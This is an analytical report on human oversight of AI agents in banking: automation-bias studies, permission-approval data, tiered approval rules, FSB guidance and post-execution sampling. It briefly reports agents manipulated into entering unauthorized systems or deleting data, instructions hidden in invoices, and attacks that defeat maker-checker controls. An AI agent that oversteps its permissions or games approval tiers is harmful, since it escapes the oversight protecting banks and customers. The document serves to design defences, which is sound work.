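*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The paper cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI product did not exist and the researchers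 chose how often it was wrong.

Other experiments found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

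*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) may explain part of the difference. Five of the studies it reviewed that found automation bias used online workers with no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing work that resembled their real jobs found much weaker evidence of the bias or none.

The experiment closest to banking had a similar result. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 of them from banking. The bankers chose between pairs of loan applicants, and their pay depended on how much their borrower repaid. Most of them saw an AI system's grades for each applicant. Participants picked an applicant the AI system had graded well above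 the other only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

That result is reassuring about bankers' independence but is weak evidence about payment approvals. People have opinions about whom to lend to, but rarely about an invoice for servicing cash machines. Each participant also made only 12 choices, so the experiment could not detect fatigue.

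Two other findings suggest when a bank's checkers will defer. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people rely on AI output more as it becomes harder to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. Many approval systems also make refusing take more effort, since approval takes one click and refusal requires filling in a form.

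EU law recognizes the problem but does little about it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that score individuals' creditworthiness, so it will seldom cover an agent that pays suppliers. Even where it applies, people who are aware of the bias may still be affected by it.

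### What an approval rate proves

Evidence from deployed agents is recent and comes mostly from one company. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Neither figure shows that users were careless. If 2% of the commands were harmful, users who refused 3% could have caught every one. Good and bad checkers can also have the same approval rate. At the bank with 30 errors a day, a team that refuses exactly those 30 proposals has a 99% approval rate, and so does a team that refuses 30 good proposals and approves every error.

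An approval rate is informative only if the bank also knows how often its agents are wrong. If 1% of proposals are wrong and the checkers refuse 0.1%, they catch at most a tenth of the errors, and fewer if any of the refusals were mistakes. In general, the share of errors caught cannot exceed the refusal rate divided by the error rate. The bank has to estimate the error rate separately, for instance by having someone slowly check a random sample of proposals against the original documents.

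Anthropic also tested whether people notice a bad request. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A bank checker who spent 34 seconds on each proposal would reach the fiftieth in about 28 minutes.

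These are the most worrying numbers available, but they have limitations. Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so approving a dangerous command had no consequences for them, whereas a bank employee who approves a fraudulent payment may have to explain it. Each tester saw one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. Bank checkers would probably do better than 13.6%, but how much better is unknown.

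People did far better in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied 18 actions during an assistant's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked these 59.6% of the time, spending about eight seconds on each of the 18 actions. The session was short and included many bad requests, so fatigue and the rarity of bad requests had little chance to affect participants. Some approvals may also have reflected what people wanted, because 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few would mind.

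No bank appears to have published how often its employees approve agents' proposals, let alone how many errors they catch. Pan writes that the industry will need evidence on where human intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay. Until banks publish such evidence, each bank has to gather its own.

### Planting errors to measure attention

A bank can measure its checkers' attention most directly by planting errors, which also help auditors test managers' reviews. The error could be a duplicate invoice or a changed account number, provided the checker's screen shows nothing unusual.

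At 3,000 proposals a day, 15 planted errors would take the team less than nine minutes to review. After 20 working days, each of the four checkers would have seen about 75. If one checker missed 15 of the 75, or 20%, his true miss rate would probably lie between 12% and 30%, too wide a range to rank him against a colleague who missed 11. If the team also missed 20% of all 300 planted errors, the range for its miss rate would narrow to 16% to 25%. The bank should therefore use a month's results to judge the process rather than individual checkers.

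The test measures only how well checkers catch the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant. If staff copy last year's frauds, a high score is weak evidence that checkers would catch a new one. Checkers may also learn to recognize the planted items, for instance because they always arrive at 10 a.m. or use suppliers nobody has heard of. A careful checker who sees a changed account number will phone the supplier, and the bank does not want to worry a real supplier about a change it invented. The software could end the test and count it as a success once the checker puts the payment on hold to make the call.

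Planted errors are less useful as a cure for inattention. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test cases did not improve detection over double screening, in which two people check each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including having two people search together, forcing people to answer more slowly, and mixing in other, more common targets. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also produced more false alarms.

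A bank could copy this by starting each shift with 20 practice proposals, half of them wrong, and showing the checker the correct answer after each one. The practice would take about 11 minutes and would give checkers feedback on whether their decisions were right, which the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study said they lacked. It is unknown whether the benefit would last through a day of payment approvals.

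### Decision times and rotation

Decision times are easy to collect because the approval software already logs them. A very short time is strong evidence that the checker didn't open the invoice, but a long time proves little because the checker may have been doing something else. Requiring a minimum time before the approve button works may only teach people to wait, and Wolfe's group had no success when it forced people to slow down. Comparing times across kinds of payment is more informative. A checker who spends 12 seconds on a monthly bill from a familiar supplier and two minutes on a first payment to a new account is probably thinking about the difference, while one who spends 25 seconds on both probably isn't.

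If minds wander during long stretches of checking, moving checkers to other work for part of the day should help, but it reduces capacity. Checkers who review for four hours a day instead of seven have 19 seconds per proposal, and the bank needs seven of them to get back to 34 seconds. The Anthropic result, if it applies at all, suggests that attention may fall within the first half-hour, so a change of task at lunchtime would come too late to prevent it. Rotation also gives checkers practice in the work they review. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment* recommends rotating reviewers into hands-on work, because agents are taking over the junior jobs in which people used to learn what a mistake looks like. A checker who has never matched an invoice by hand may not recognize a bad match.

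### Fewer requests, and better ones

Sending checkers fewer proposals is the most promising remedy because it gives them more time for each one and can make errors less rare among those they review. Suppose fixed rules settle 2,700 of the 3,000 proposals and leave 300 for checkers. Each checker then has more than five and a half minutes per proposal. If those 300 include 20 of the day's 30 errors, the error rate in the queue rises from 1% to almost 7%.

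But the other ten errors go out without anyone seeing them. Checkers who read all 3,000 and missed 30% of the errors, as in Wolfe's experiments, would have let only nine through. Checkers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would have let 26 through. Whether cutting the queue helps therefore depends on how well checkers were doing before and how well the rules pick out the errors. To measure both, a bank needs to plant errors among the actions the rules send to checkers and among those they let through.

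It also matters who decides which requests no longer need approval. By June 2026 nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules to allow certain commands, and most of these rules were so broad that they let the agent run almost anything. A button reading "always approve this supplier" would tempt a tired checker at a bank in the same way. Changing what needs approval should itself require maker-checker, and the person whose queue it shortens should not approve it.

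Fewer requests do not always make people more careful. Another 35 of Yan's participants set rules in advance for what the assistant could do, and in 114 of their 140 rules they chose to have it ask them each time. They received 11 requests on average, compared with 18 for participants who were asked about every action, but they approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they saw, compared with 40% for the other group. Yan did not assign all the participants at random, so the comparison is imperfect. Both groups reported feeling highly in control, which suggests that a bank cannot measure its checkers' attention by asking them how they feel.

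The form of approval requests may matter as much as their number. Claude Code users refused 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Some of those refusals must have been about taste rather than danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users caught dangerous plans, but it does show that people were engaging with the question. A bank's equivalent of a plan might be a single request to pay 28 invoices that match their orders, with two that do not match listed separately. The policy engine would then have to restrict the agent to that list, because a checker who approves a plan has not seen the payments that result from it.

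### Rewarding justified refusals

Checkers usually have more reason to approve than to refuse, because an approval clears the queue while a refusal may bring a complaint from the supplier and a question from the manager. Dan Leiva, who advises executives on AI, argues in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that people will not stop a process if they expect to be penalized for it. At the least, a bank should not rate its checkers by how many proposals they clear, and it should make refusing no more work than approving, for example by letting checkers pick a reason from a short list.

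A bank could go further and reward refusals. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards made people less likely to miss rare targets, although how often the targets appeared still had a larger effect. The bank should pay only for refusals that a second employee finds justified, because paying for all refusals would encourage checkers to refuse good payments. Even if checkers refused just 5% of the 2,970 correct proposals out of caution, that would be about 148 a day, and resolving them at ten minutes each would take about 25 of the team's 28 hours.

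## Tiers of agent action by value, reversibility and customer impact

If four checkers can properly review only 560 of an agent's 3,000 daily proposals, the bank has to choose which ones to send them. It can do this by sorting actions into tiers, each with its own approval rule. In 2026 financial regulators began to recommend something similar, but left each bank to set the boundaries between tiers.

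### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final text

On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, published a draft of 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms that use AI. The draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes human approval of every decision as one form of oversight among several, suited to cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. In other cases a firm might have people step in only when the AI system's confidence is low, or set an agent's limits in advance and keep a way to shut it down.

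For agents that move money, the FSB's draft lists human approval or dual authorization of transactions "above a certain value", which would let an agent make smaller payments alone. The draft doesn't suggest a figure. It also lists a stricter option, keeping agents out of payment systems so that a person has to carry out each transaction. The FSB calls its practices a menu, so a bank could use the stricter option for customers' money, which the draft singles out for particular care, and the value threshold for its own bills.

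Besides a value threshold, the draft suggested human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original task. A value threshold alone would not stop an agent from replacing a supplier's account number.

The FSB published the final version on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. A payment above a set value can still be a trigger, as can a new payee or a recently changed phone number.

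The final text keeps much of the draft. It still ties the intensity of oversight to a use's materiality (its importance to the firm), risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). The 12 practices remain voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) also describes a case study from the report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorized systems. One agent tried to delete data files, which a payment limit would not have prevented.

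The FSB dropped its draft suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls to agents, treating them as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it instead asks firms to recognize that agents "do not reason like humans" and that their actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

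A bank raises a clerk's approval limit from £5,000 to £10,000 because somebody who handles smaller payments sensibly will probably handle larger ones sensibly too. That assumption may not hold for agents. An agent could process a thousand £5,000 invoices correctly and then misread the first £10,000 one because it has a different layout. A bank should therefore set limits for each kind of action and reconsider them whenever the agent's tools or instructions change, even if the agent has a good record.

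### The case against a single figure

In its draft, the FSB left the value threshold to each firm and said it did not intend to impose a prescriptive approach.

There is a good case against a universal threshold. A £10,000 threshold might catch almost no payments at a small savings bank and most of them at a bank that serves multinationals. A fixed figure would also go out of date as agents improve. Case studies also pose a problem, because an examiner could treat one insurer's solution as a checklist for everyone else.

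A bank that sets its own approval triggers can set them to suit its staffing budget. It could choose a £100,000 threshold because it has only two checkers, and describe the threshold as risk-based. The SEC's approach to brokers' trading limits avoids this while still letting brokers choose the figure, because they must be able to justify their choice. Supervisors could let banks set their own thresholds on the same condition.

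Triggers should be specific, partly because problems can develop quickly. According to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the June draft warned that the risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" and that agents could depart from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can intervene. A trigger such as "unusual transactions" is little use to a policy engine unless somebody has defined "unusual" beforehand.

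### Singapore and the United States

Singapore has described in more detail how such triggers might operate. *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, a non-binding paper from July 2026, provides for four outcomes when an agent proposes an action: execute, execute and flag, escalate, or deny. In ordinary maker-checker, a payment either waits for a checker or doesn't. The main addition is "execute and flag", where the payment goes out at once and an employee can look at it later.

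The paper exists alongside a general framework for agents in all industries. Singapore's government published the framework in January 2026, asking organizations to define the checkpoints where a person must approve an agent's actions. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, leads the workstream that produced the FSB's practices, according to a June press release (FSB, 2026).

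In 2026, US bank supervisors revised their guidance on model risk, which covers how banks test and monitor the models behind their decisions, and left agentic AI out of its scope. The guidance therefore gives US banks no rule on which agent actions need approval. The exclusion does not exempt agents from other requirements, and the FDIC's expectation that no one person should control a transaction from beginning to end still applies to the employees who work with them.

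### Three factors

A bank has to set its own tiers, because none of these texts gives a finished list. It has to judge each action by its value, reversibility and effect on customers, and each of these is easy to measure wrongly.

Value should mean the amount the bank or its customer could lose if the action is wrong. For a duplicate payment, that is the whole payment. If the agent sends £84,000 instead of £48,000, it is the £36,000 excess. Changing a payee's account number moves no money, but its value is the total of the payments that will go to the new account before somebody notices. If the bank pays a supplier £48,000 a month and the supplier complains after the second missing payment, the value is £96,000.

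Reversibility is the share of that value the bank could still recover when it discovers the mistake. It depends on the payment system and on who has the money. A known supplier will usually return a duplicate payment, but a thief will not. Even when thefts were reported in time, the FBI's fund-freezing team froze only 58% of the stolen money in 2025, so a bank should expect to recover 80% of a payment only if it knows the payee.

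Customer impact covers how a mistake affects people, apart from the sum involved. A customer may lose access to her account, miss out on a loan, or have her details sent to a stranger. The bank should also consider whether she would notice the mistake. She will soon find out that her card doesn't work, but she may never learn that an agent misread her payslip when it turned down her loan application.

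### When approval is worth its cost

Based on value and reversibility, a bank can estimate what an approval is worth by multiplying four numbers: the agent's error rate, the amount at risk, the share of that amount the bank could not recover, and the share of errors a checker catches. The first three multiplied together give the average loss per payment without a check, and the fourth gives the share of that loss a check would prevent. Approval is worthwhile when the product of all four exceeds the cost of the review.

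Suppose 0.5% of an agent's payments are wrong and a checker catches 70% of the errors. Checking a £2,000 payment that is 80% recoverable then prevents an expected loss of £1.40 (0.005 × £2,000 × 0.2 × 0.7). For a £250,000 payment that is only 5% recoverable, the figure is about £831. If a checker costs the bank £40 an hour, a three-minute review costs £2, so the bank should let the first payment go and check the second.

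The table gives the average loss that one review prevents, with the same error and catch rates.

| Payment | 80% recoverable | 5% recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | £1.40 | £6.65 |
| £48,000 | £33.60 | £159.60 |
| £250,000 | £175.00 | £831.25 |

The bank finds the threshold by dividing the £2 cost by the other three numbers. Approval becomes worthwhile at about £2,860 if the bank can recover 80% of the money, and at about £600 if it can recover only 5%. Instant payments to unfamiliar accounts therefore need a much lower threshold than ordinary transfers to established suppliers.

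The same method works for record changes. If £96,000 is at risk and 5% of it is recoverable, checking the supplier's new account number prevents an average loss of about £319. A ten-minute call and a three-minute approval cost less than £9.

The error and catch rates are guesses, but some of the results hardly depend on them. Even a perfect checker would save only £2 on the £2,000 payment that is 80% recoverable, which just covers the cost of the check. On the £250,000 payment, a checker as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would still save about £161. The guesses matter for payments between these two. If the agent's error rate were 0.05%, both thresholds would be ten times higher.

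A bank needs good evidence before it assumes a low error rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, it would have to check 598 randomly chosen payments and find no errors. For 0.05%, it would need about 6,000. It should also estimate the rate separately for each kind of payment.

The £2 also understates the cost of a review. If checkers wrongly refuse 5% of good payments and each refusal takes ten minutes to sort out, the average cost rises to about £2.33 and the higher threshold to about £3,300. The bank loses more when small payments distract checkers from large ones. Suppose it adds 1,000 of the £2,000 payments to the checkers' queue, and the extra work cuts their catch rate from 70% to 50%. Reviewing the small payments takes 50 hours and prevents an average loss of £1 on each, or £1,000 in all. If the queue also contains ten of the £250,000 payments, the lower catch rate loses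 the bank an extra £2,375 on those.

When the number of checkers is fixed, the bank should review agents' proposals in order of the loss a review would prevent, largest first. If the highest-ranked payment left unchecked at the end of the day would have justified the £12 cost of a review, the bank has too few checkers.

The formula can also show when a second approver is worthwhile. After one checker has caught 70% of the errors, an average loss of about £356 remains on the £250,000 payment. A second checker who catches 70% of the remaining errors saves £249. One who looks at the same screen and makes the same assumptions might catch only 10%, saving about £36. Either saving covers the cost of a second approval. For a £48,000 payment that is 80% recoverable, the second checker saves about £10 at the 70% catch rate and only £1.44 at 10%, so adding approvers without giving them different information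 may waste their time.

For very large payments, a bank should be stricter than the formula suggests. The formula treats one loss of £50 million as equal to a thousand losses of £50,000, but only the first could put a small bank out of business.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is harm to customers. If an agent wrongly freezes a customer's account, no money leaves the bank, so the value at risk is zero and the formula would never require approval. Yet the customer might miss a rent payment or be unable to buy food over a weekend.

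A bank can partly account for harm that has no obvious monetary value by asking how bad it would have to be to justify a review. With a 0.5% error rate, a 70% catch rate and irreversible harm, a £2 review is worthwhile if the average mistake does more than about £570 of harm. Most people would probably rather lose a few hundred pounds than be locked out of their only account for a week. The comparison is crude, but without it the bank would count the lockout as no harm at all.

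Leaving out customer harm also biases the agent's decisions. A value-based rule sends the agent's loan recommendations to an employee because they put the bank's money at risk, but lets its rejections go out unreviewed. Employees would then correct mistaken recommendations but never see mistaken rejections. The FSB's draft lists a right for customers to appeal against AI decisions on loans, but an appeal helps only those who suspect a mistake and have time to pursue it.

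The formula also applies to each payment separately. If an agent pays a £48,000 invoice in 24 instalments of £2,000, reviewing each instalment saves £1.40, which is less than the £2 review cost, whereas reviewing the whole invoice would save £33.60. The policy engine should therefore add up payments for the same invoice or payee before choosing the tier, as well as enforcing any cumulative limit.

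Criminals can exploit a threshold too. Those who learn that payments under £2,860 to existing suppliers go out unchecked will send forged invoices for £2,800 in those suppliers' names. If 2% of invoices just below the threshold were bad, reviewing one would save almost £8 on average. A threshold can therefore raise the error rate near it, which is one reason to check a random sample of the payments below it.

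An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. It might change a customer's phone number on Monday, raise her transfer limit on Tuesday and pay a new payee on Wednesday. The bank can easily reverse the first two steps, and the third may be small enough to need no approval. An agent might also look up one customer's record, which is routine, then look up 10,000 more and attach the results to an email.

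The FSB's draft recommends monitoring the intermediate steps an agent takes, including whether it opens customer records more broadly than its task requires. Monitoring helps most if it affects the next decision. A payment soon after a change of phone number should go to a higher tier, and so should a request to open a 200th customer record within an hour.

### Eleven actions and their tiers

The table sorts eleven common actions into five tiers. These are Singapore's four outcomes, with "escalate" split into one tier that needs one approval and another that needs two. The assignments and figures are illustrative.

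| Action | What a mistake costs | Can the bank undo it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice with its purchase order | Nothing until somebody pays | Yes | 1: execute |
| Refund a £20 fee to the customer's own account | £20 | Usually | 2: execute and flag |
| Pay £2,000 to a verified supplier | Up to £2,000 | Usually | 2: execute and flag |
| Hold a suspicious card payment for an hour | An inconvenience to the customer | Yes | 2: execute and flag |
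| Pay £48,000 to a verified supplier | Up to £48,000 | Usually | 3: one employee approves |
| Freeze a customer's account until further notice | Missed bills, no access to money | The freeze, but not its effects | 3: one employee approves |
| Reject a loan application | A lost home or business opportunity | Only if somebody notices | 3: one employee approves |
| Change a customer's phone number | Possibly the whole balance | The number, but rarely the transfers | 3: one employee approves, with a message to the old number |
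| Change a supplier's account number | All payments until somebody notices | The number, but rarely the payments | 4: one employee calls the supplier, another approves |
| Send a £250,000 instant payment | Up to £250,000 | Rarely | 4: two employees approve |
| Create a staff login or change an approval rule | No clear limit | Only if somebody notices | 5: deny |

The formula combines value and reversibility because a large payment the bank can easily recover puts little money at risk. Customer impact should set a minimum tier. If the bank averaged all three factors, an account freeze would fall in a low tier despite its effect on the customer, because it moves no money and is easy to lift.

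The short hold and the indefinite freeze are in different tiers because waiting for approval can also do harm. If an agent sees a thief emptying an account at 2 a.m. and has to wait for an employee, the money will be gone by morning. The agent can therefore stop a payment for an hour without approval, but an employee has to decide whether the customer loses access to the account for longer, which requires somebody on call at night.

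The last row is the only outright ban, and a scenario in the FSB's draft helps to justify it. The Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a public-private body that helps UK financial firms prepare for disruption, added the scenario to its library in 2026. In it, a criminal uses AI agents to get around a firm's internal controls and create staff accounts, then uses the accounts for theft and unauthorized transactions. Anybody who can create two staff accounts can act as both maker and checker, which would defeat every approval in the table.

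Some of the other rows are debatable. A bank that receives thousands of loan applications a day might find it impractical to have an employee approve every rejection. It could let the agent reject applicants who fail a fixed requirement, such as a minimum age, and send only rejections that depend on judgment to an employee. Many banks already let customers change their own phone numbers online, so an employee's approval may seem excessive for a change that a customer made after logging in securely. Approval makes more sense when the agent took the new number from an email.

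The policy engine should assign the tier from the payment message and the bank's own records. If the agent could describe a new payee as an existing one, it could move its own payment to a lower tier, either by mistake or by following instructions hidden in an invoice. The engine also has to consider recent events. The £48,000 payment to Acme normally needs one approval, but it belongs in tier 4 if somebody changed Acme's account number 12 days ago without calling the company to confirm. Any action the table doesn't cover should go to an employee, who can decide whether to add a row.

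The bank should then check whether its staff can handle the resulting number of approvals. If 2,500 of the 3,000 daily proposals fall into tiers 1 and 2, 440 into tier 3 and 60 into tier 4, the checkers have to complete 560 approvals, which at three minutes each takes all 28 of the team's hours. That leaves no time to phone suppliers. If 20 of the tier 4 proposals are changes of account number, the calls take more than three hours, so the bank needs a fifth person for at least half of each day. If it raises the tier 3 threshold to avoid hiring that person, it should record how much extra loss it expects to accept.

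## Approval before execution or sampling afterwards

Under the tiers described above, 2,500 of the bank's 3,000 daily actions take effect before any employee has looked at them. Staff can review some of them later (post-execution sampling). They can also approve in advance a plan or rule that will produce thousands of actions. The choice matters more at high volume. Suppose a larger bank's agents carry out 10,000 actions a day and get 0.5% of them, or 50, wrong. A careful review takes three minutes.

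| What the employee signs off | Errors it can stop | Errors it misses or finds late | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | Any the checker notices | Any the checker overlooks | 500 hours |
| A batch of 100 | Odd totals, duplicates, several payments to one new account | One wrong digit in the list | 5 hours, at three minutes a batch |
| A plan | The wrong task, or the wrong set of customers | Mistakes in carrying it out | A few minutes per plan |
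| A rule | Faulty logic, before it affects anybody | False data, cases nobody foresaw | Perhaps an hour per rule |
| Nothing, unless somebody objects during a hold window | Those somebody spots in time | Those nobody looks at | The delay, plus any reviews |
| A 2% sample of finished work | Repeats, once staff fix the cause | Finds about one error in 50, after it has taken effect | 10 hours |

### Signing off a batch, a plan or a rule

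Approving each action individually would take more than 70 full-time checkers. A checker who approves payments in batches of 100 needs five hours, and she can see patterns that don't show up in individual approvals, such as three payments to the same new account. But she is unlikely to notice one wrong account number in the list. At a 0.5% error rate, about 39% of batches contain at least one error, so the software should let her remove a single payment and release the rest.

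Approving an agent's plan can catch mistakes that are hard to see when approving its actions one at a time. Suppose a bank asks an agent to write to customers with dormant accounts, and the agent's plan treats an account as dormant if nobody has logged in for six months. An employee who reads the plan can see that it would include customers who only use their cards, but one who approves the letters individually probably won't, because each letter looks fine. Even if the plan is good, the agent can make mistakes while carrying it out. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB warned in a draft that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them.

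When staff approve a rule, they approve every future case it covers. This works best when ordinary software applies the rule. If staff approve "pay invoices that match their orders to within 1%" and a policy engine does the matching, they know what they have agreed to. If a language model decides what counts as a match, they have approved only a description of what the model is supposed to do.

### A bank that approves its agent's fraud rules

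The FSB's draft includes a case study of a large international bank whose agent looks for new fraud patterns in payments and proposes rules to intercept them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every new rule before it goes live. The draft does not name the bank, but it is almost certainly Commonwealth Bank of Australia, since CommBank (2026) published the same figures in April. The bank built the agent in three months and has used it to help write or update three quarters of its card fraud rules. Fraud losses in the first half of its 2026 financial year were more than 20% lower than a year earlier.

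Analysts at Commonwealth Bank approve the rules that decide which payments to stop. The Asian Banker classes this as the most hands-on form of oversight in the draft, but that is true only of the rules, not of the payments. The bank processes more than 20 million payments a day, and checking them all at three minutes each would take more than a million hours.

The number of rule changes is small enough for analysts to review each one. In September, CommBank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* (2026) reported that staff working with the agent had updated most of the bank's roughly 3,000 fraud rules "in recent months". If that means 1,500 rules in four months, it is about 18 each working day, and three analysts could spend nearly an hour reviewing each.

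An hour is reasonable for a decision with such wide effects. A rule that wrongly stopped one payment in 10,000 would block 2,000 payments a day at this bank. Before approving a rule, an analyst can run it on last month's payments. If it would have stopped 400 payments, of which 30 were fraudulent, she can decide whether catching the 30 justifies inconveniencing the other 370 customers. She can't test it on types of fraud that don't exist yet, so each rule should have a review date.

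The reported results are encouraging for the bank's fraud defences, but they are weak evidence for the agent and even weaker evidence for the approval step. The FSB's draft says the agent helped cut losses by over 20%, whereas CommBank's own announcement says only that its fraud detection technology as a whole played a role. The figure covers July to December 2025, and CommBank attributes that period's fall of about 20% in customer losses to AI detection and prevention generally. The bank announced the agent in April 2026 without saying when the agent started work, so it may have operated for only part of the period or none of it.

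*CommBank deploys AI to spot emerging fraud patterns* (Bacudo, 2026) notes that the bank did not disclose how many analysts would use the system or whether it had measurably changed scam losses or false positives. The bank also has not published how many proposed rules its analysts reject or correct. Their review might make no difference to the results if they approve every rule, but it may be preventing a great deal of harm if they reject one in five. The share of rules the agent helped write does not show how many the analysts reject.

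CommBank also reported in September that it now puts rules into effect in minutes instead of days. If that time includes the analysts' review, they can't be spending long on each rule, but the review may be as thorough as before if the time covers only the steps after approval. The bank could find out whether approval helps by running the rejected rules without letting them stop payments, and recording which payments they would have stopped. After a month it would know how often its analysts were right to reject a rule.

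### What a 2% sample finds

An approved rule can still produce bad results, and so can an agent that acts without approval. The FSB's draft therefore suggests that people periodically spot-check the output of generative AI systems. The sample size affects how quickly these checks reveal a problem.

A 2% sample of 10,000 daily actions is 200 a day. With an error rate of 0.5%, a day's sample contains one error on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%. After three days and 600 reviews, the chance of having sampled at least one error is 95%. By then about 150 wrong actions have taken effect, or about 200 if each day's sample is reviewed the following day.

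Each error has a 2% chance of being in the sample, so an agent makes about 148 errors before the sample is 95% likely to include one. That number hardly depends on how accurate the agent is, but an agent with an error rate of 0.05% would take 30 days to make that many errors, and one with a rate of 5% would take less than a day. The bank can reduce the number of errors only by reviewing a larger share of actions. The last column below assumes that each error costs £400, as a wrong £2,000 payment would if the bank recovered 80% of it.

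| Share reviewed | Staff hours a day | Errors before a 95% chance of seeing one | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 298 | £119,000 |
| 2% | 10 | 148 | £59,000 |
| 5% | 25 | 58 | £23,000 |
| 10% | 50 | 28 | £11,000 |

These figures assume that reviewers recognize every error they see. If they catch only 70%, the 2% sample needs about 212 errors, or more than four days. Errors will also be rare in the sample, so reviewers may miss them for the same reasons checkers do.

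Finding one error is useful mainly because it helps reviewers find others. Suppose a reviewer discovers that the agent paid a dollar invoice in pounds. If she corrects only that payment, the bank has used ten hours of staff time to fix one of the day's 50 errors. If she searches for every dollar invoice the agent has handled since its last update, she may find dozens of the same mistake and prevent more. Somebody must have the authority to do both. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that in October 2026 the FCA found firms that had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance, and so had no clear route for escalating problems.

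Sampling is slower to show that an agent has become worse. If an update doubles the error rate from 0.5% to 1%, ten days of samples will contain about 20 errors instead of the usual ten. A bank that investigates whenever it counts 16 or more will notice the change about 84% of the time, and will investigate needlessly in about 5% of ten-day periods when the error rate hasn't changed. In those first ten days after the update, the agent will have made 1,000 errors, 500 more than at the old rate.

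Sampling after execution is weakest against single incidents. A payment on one forged £250,000 invoice has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, and even if a reviewer picks it, the money has already gone.

### Weighting the sample towards risk

The bank can find more errors with the same 200 reviews by choosing more carefully which actions to review. Suppose 1,000 of the daily actions have some feature that makes mistakes more likely, such as a new payee or an unfamiliar invoice layout, and that these contain 30 of the 50 errors. The bank reviews 150 of these actions and 50 of the other 9,000.

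| | Plain 2% sample | Risk-weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in an average day's sample | 1 | 4.6 |
| Chance of seeing an error on the first day | 63% | 99% |
| Errors before a 95% chance of seeing one | 148 | 32 |
| The same, if all the errors are in the 9,000 routine actions | 148 | 538 |

Weighting helps when the bank has guessed correctly where its agent goes wrong, but it takes reviews away from everything else, as the last row shows. An agent that starts to misread ordinary invoices from familiar suppliers would make 538 errors before the bank could be 95% sure of having seen one. The bank should therefore always keep part of the sample purely random, and move reviews towards any kind of action in which the random part turns up errors.

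The error rate in a weighted sample is also higher than the agent's true error rate. Dividing 4.6 errors by 200 reviews gives 2.3%, when the true rate is 0.5%. The bank reviewed 150 of the 1,000 risky actions, so to correct the estimate it has to count each error found among them as 6.7 errors. It has to count each error found among the routine actions as 180. One routine error can then raise a day's estimate by almost two percentage points, so the bank should average the results over several weeks.

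Ordinary software should select the sample after the agent has finished, and the agent should not be able to know which actions will be in it. Reviewers, like checkers, need the original documents as well as the agent's log.

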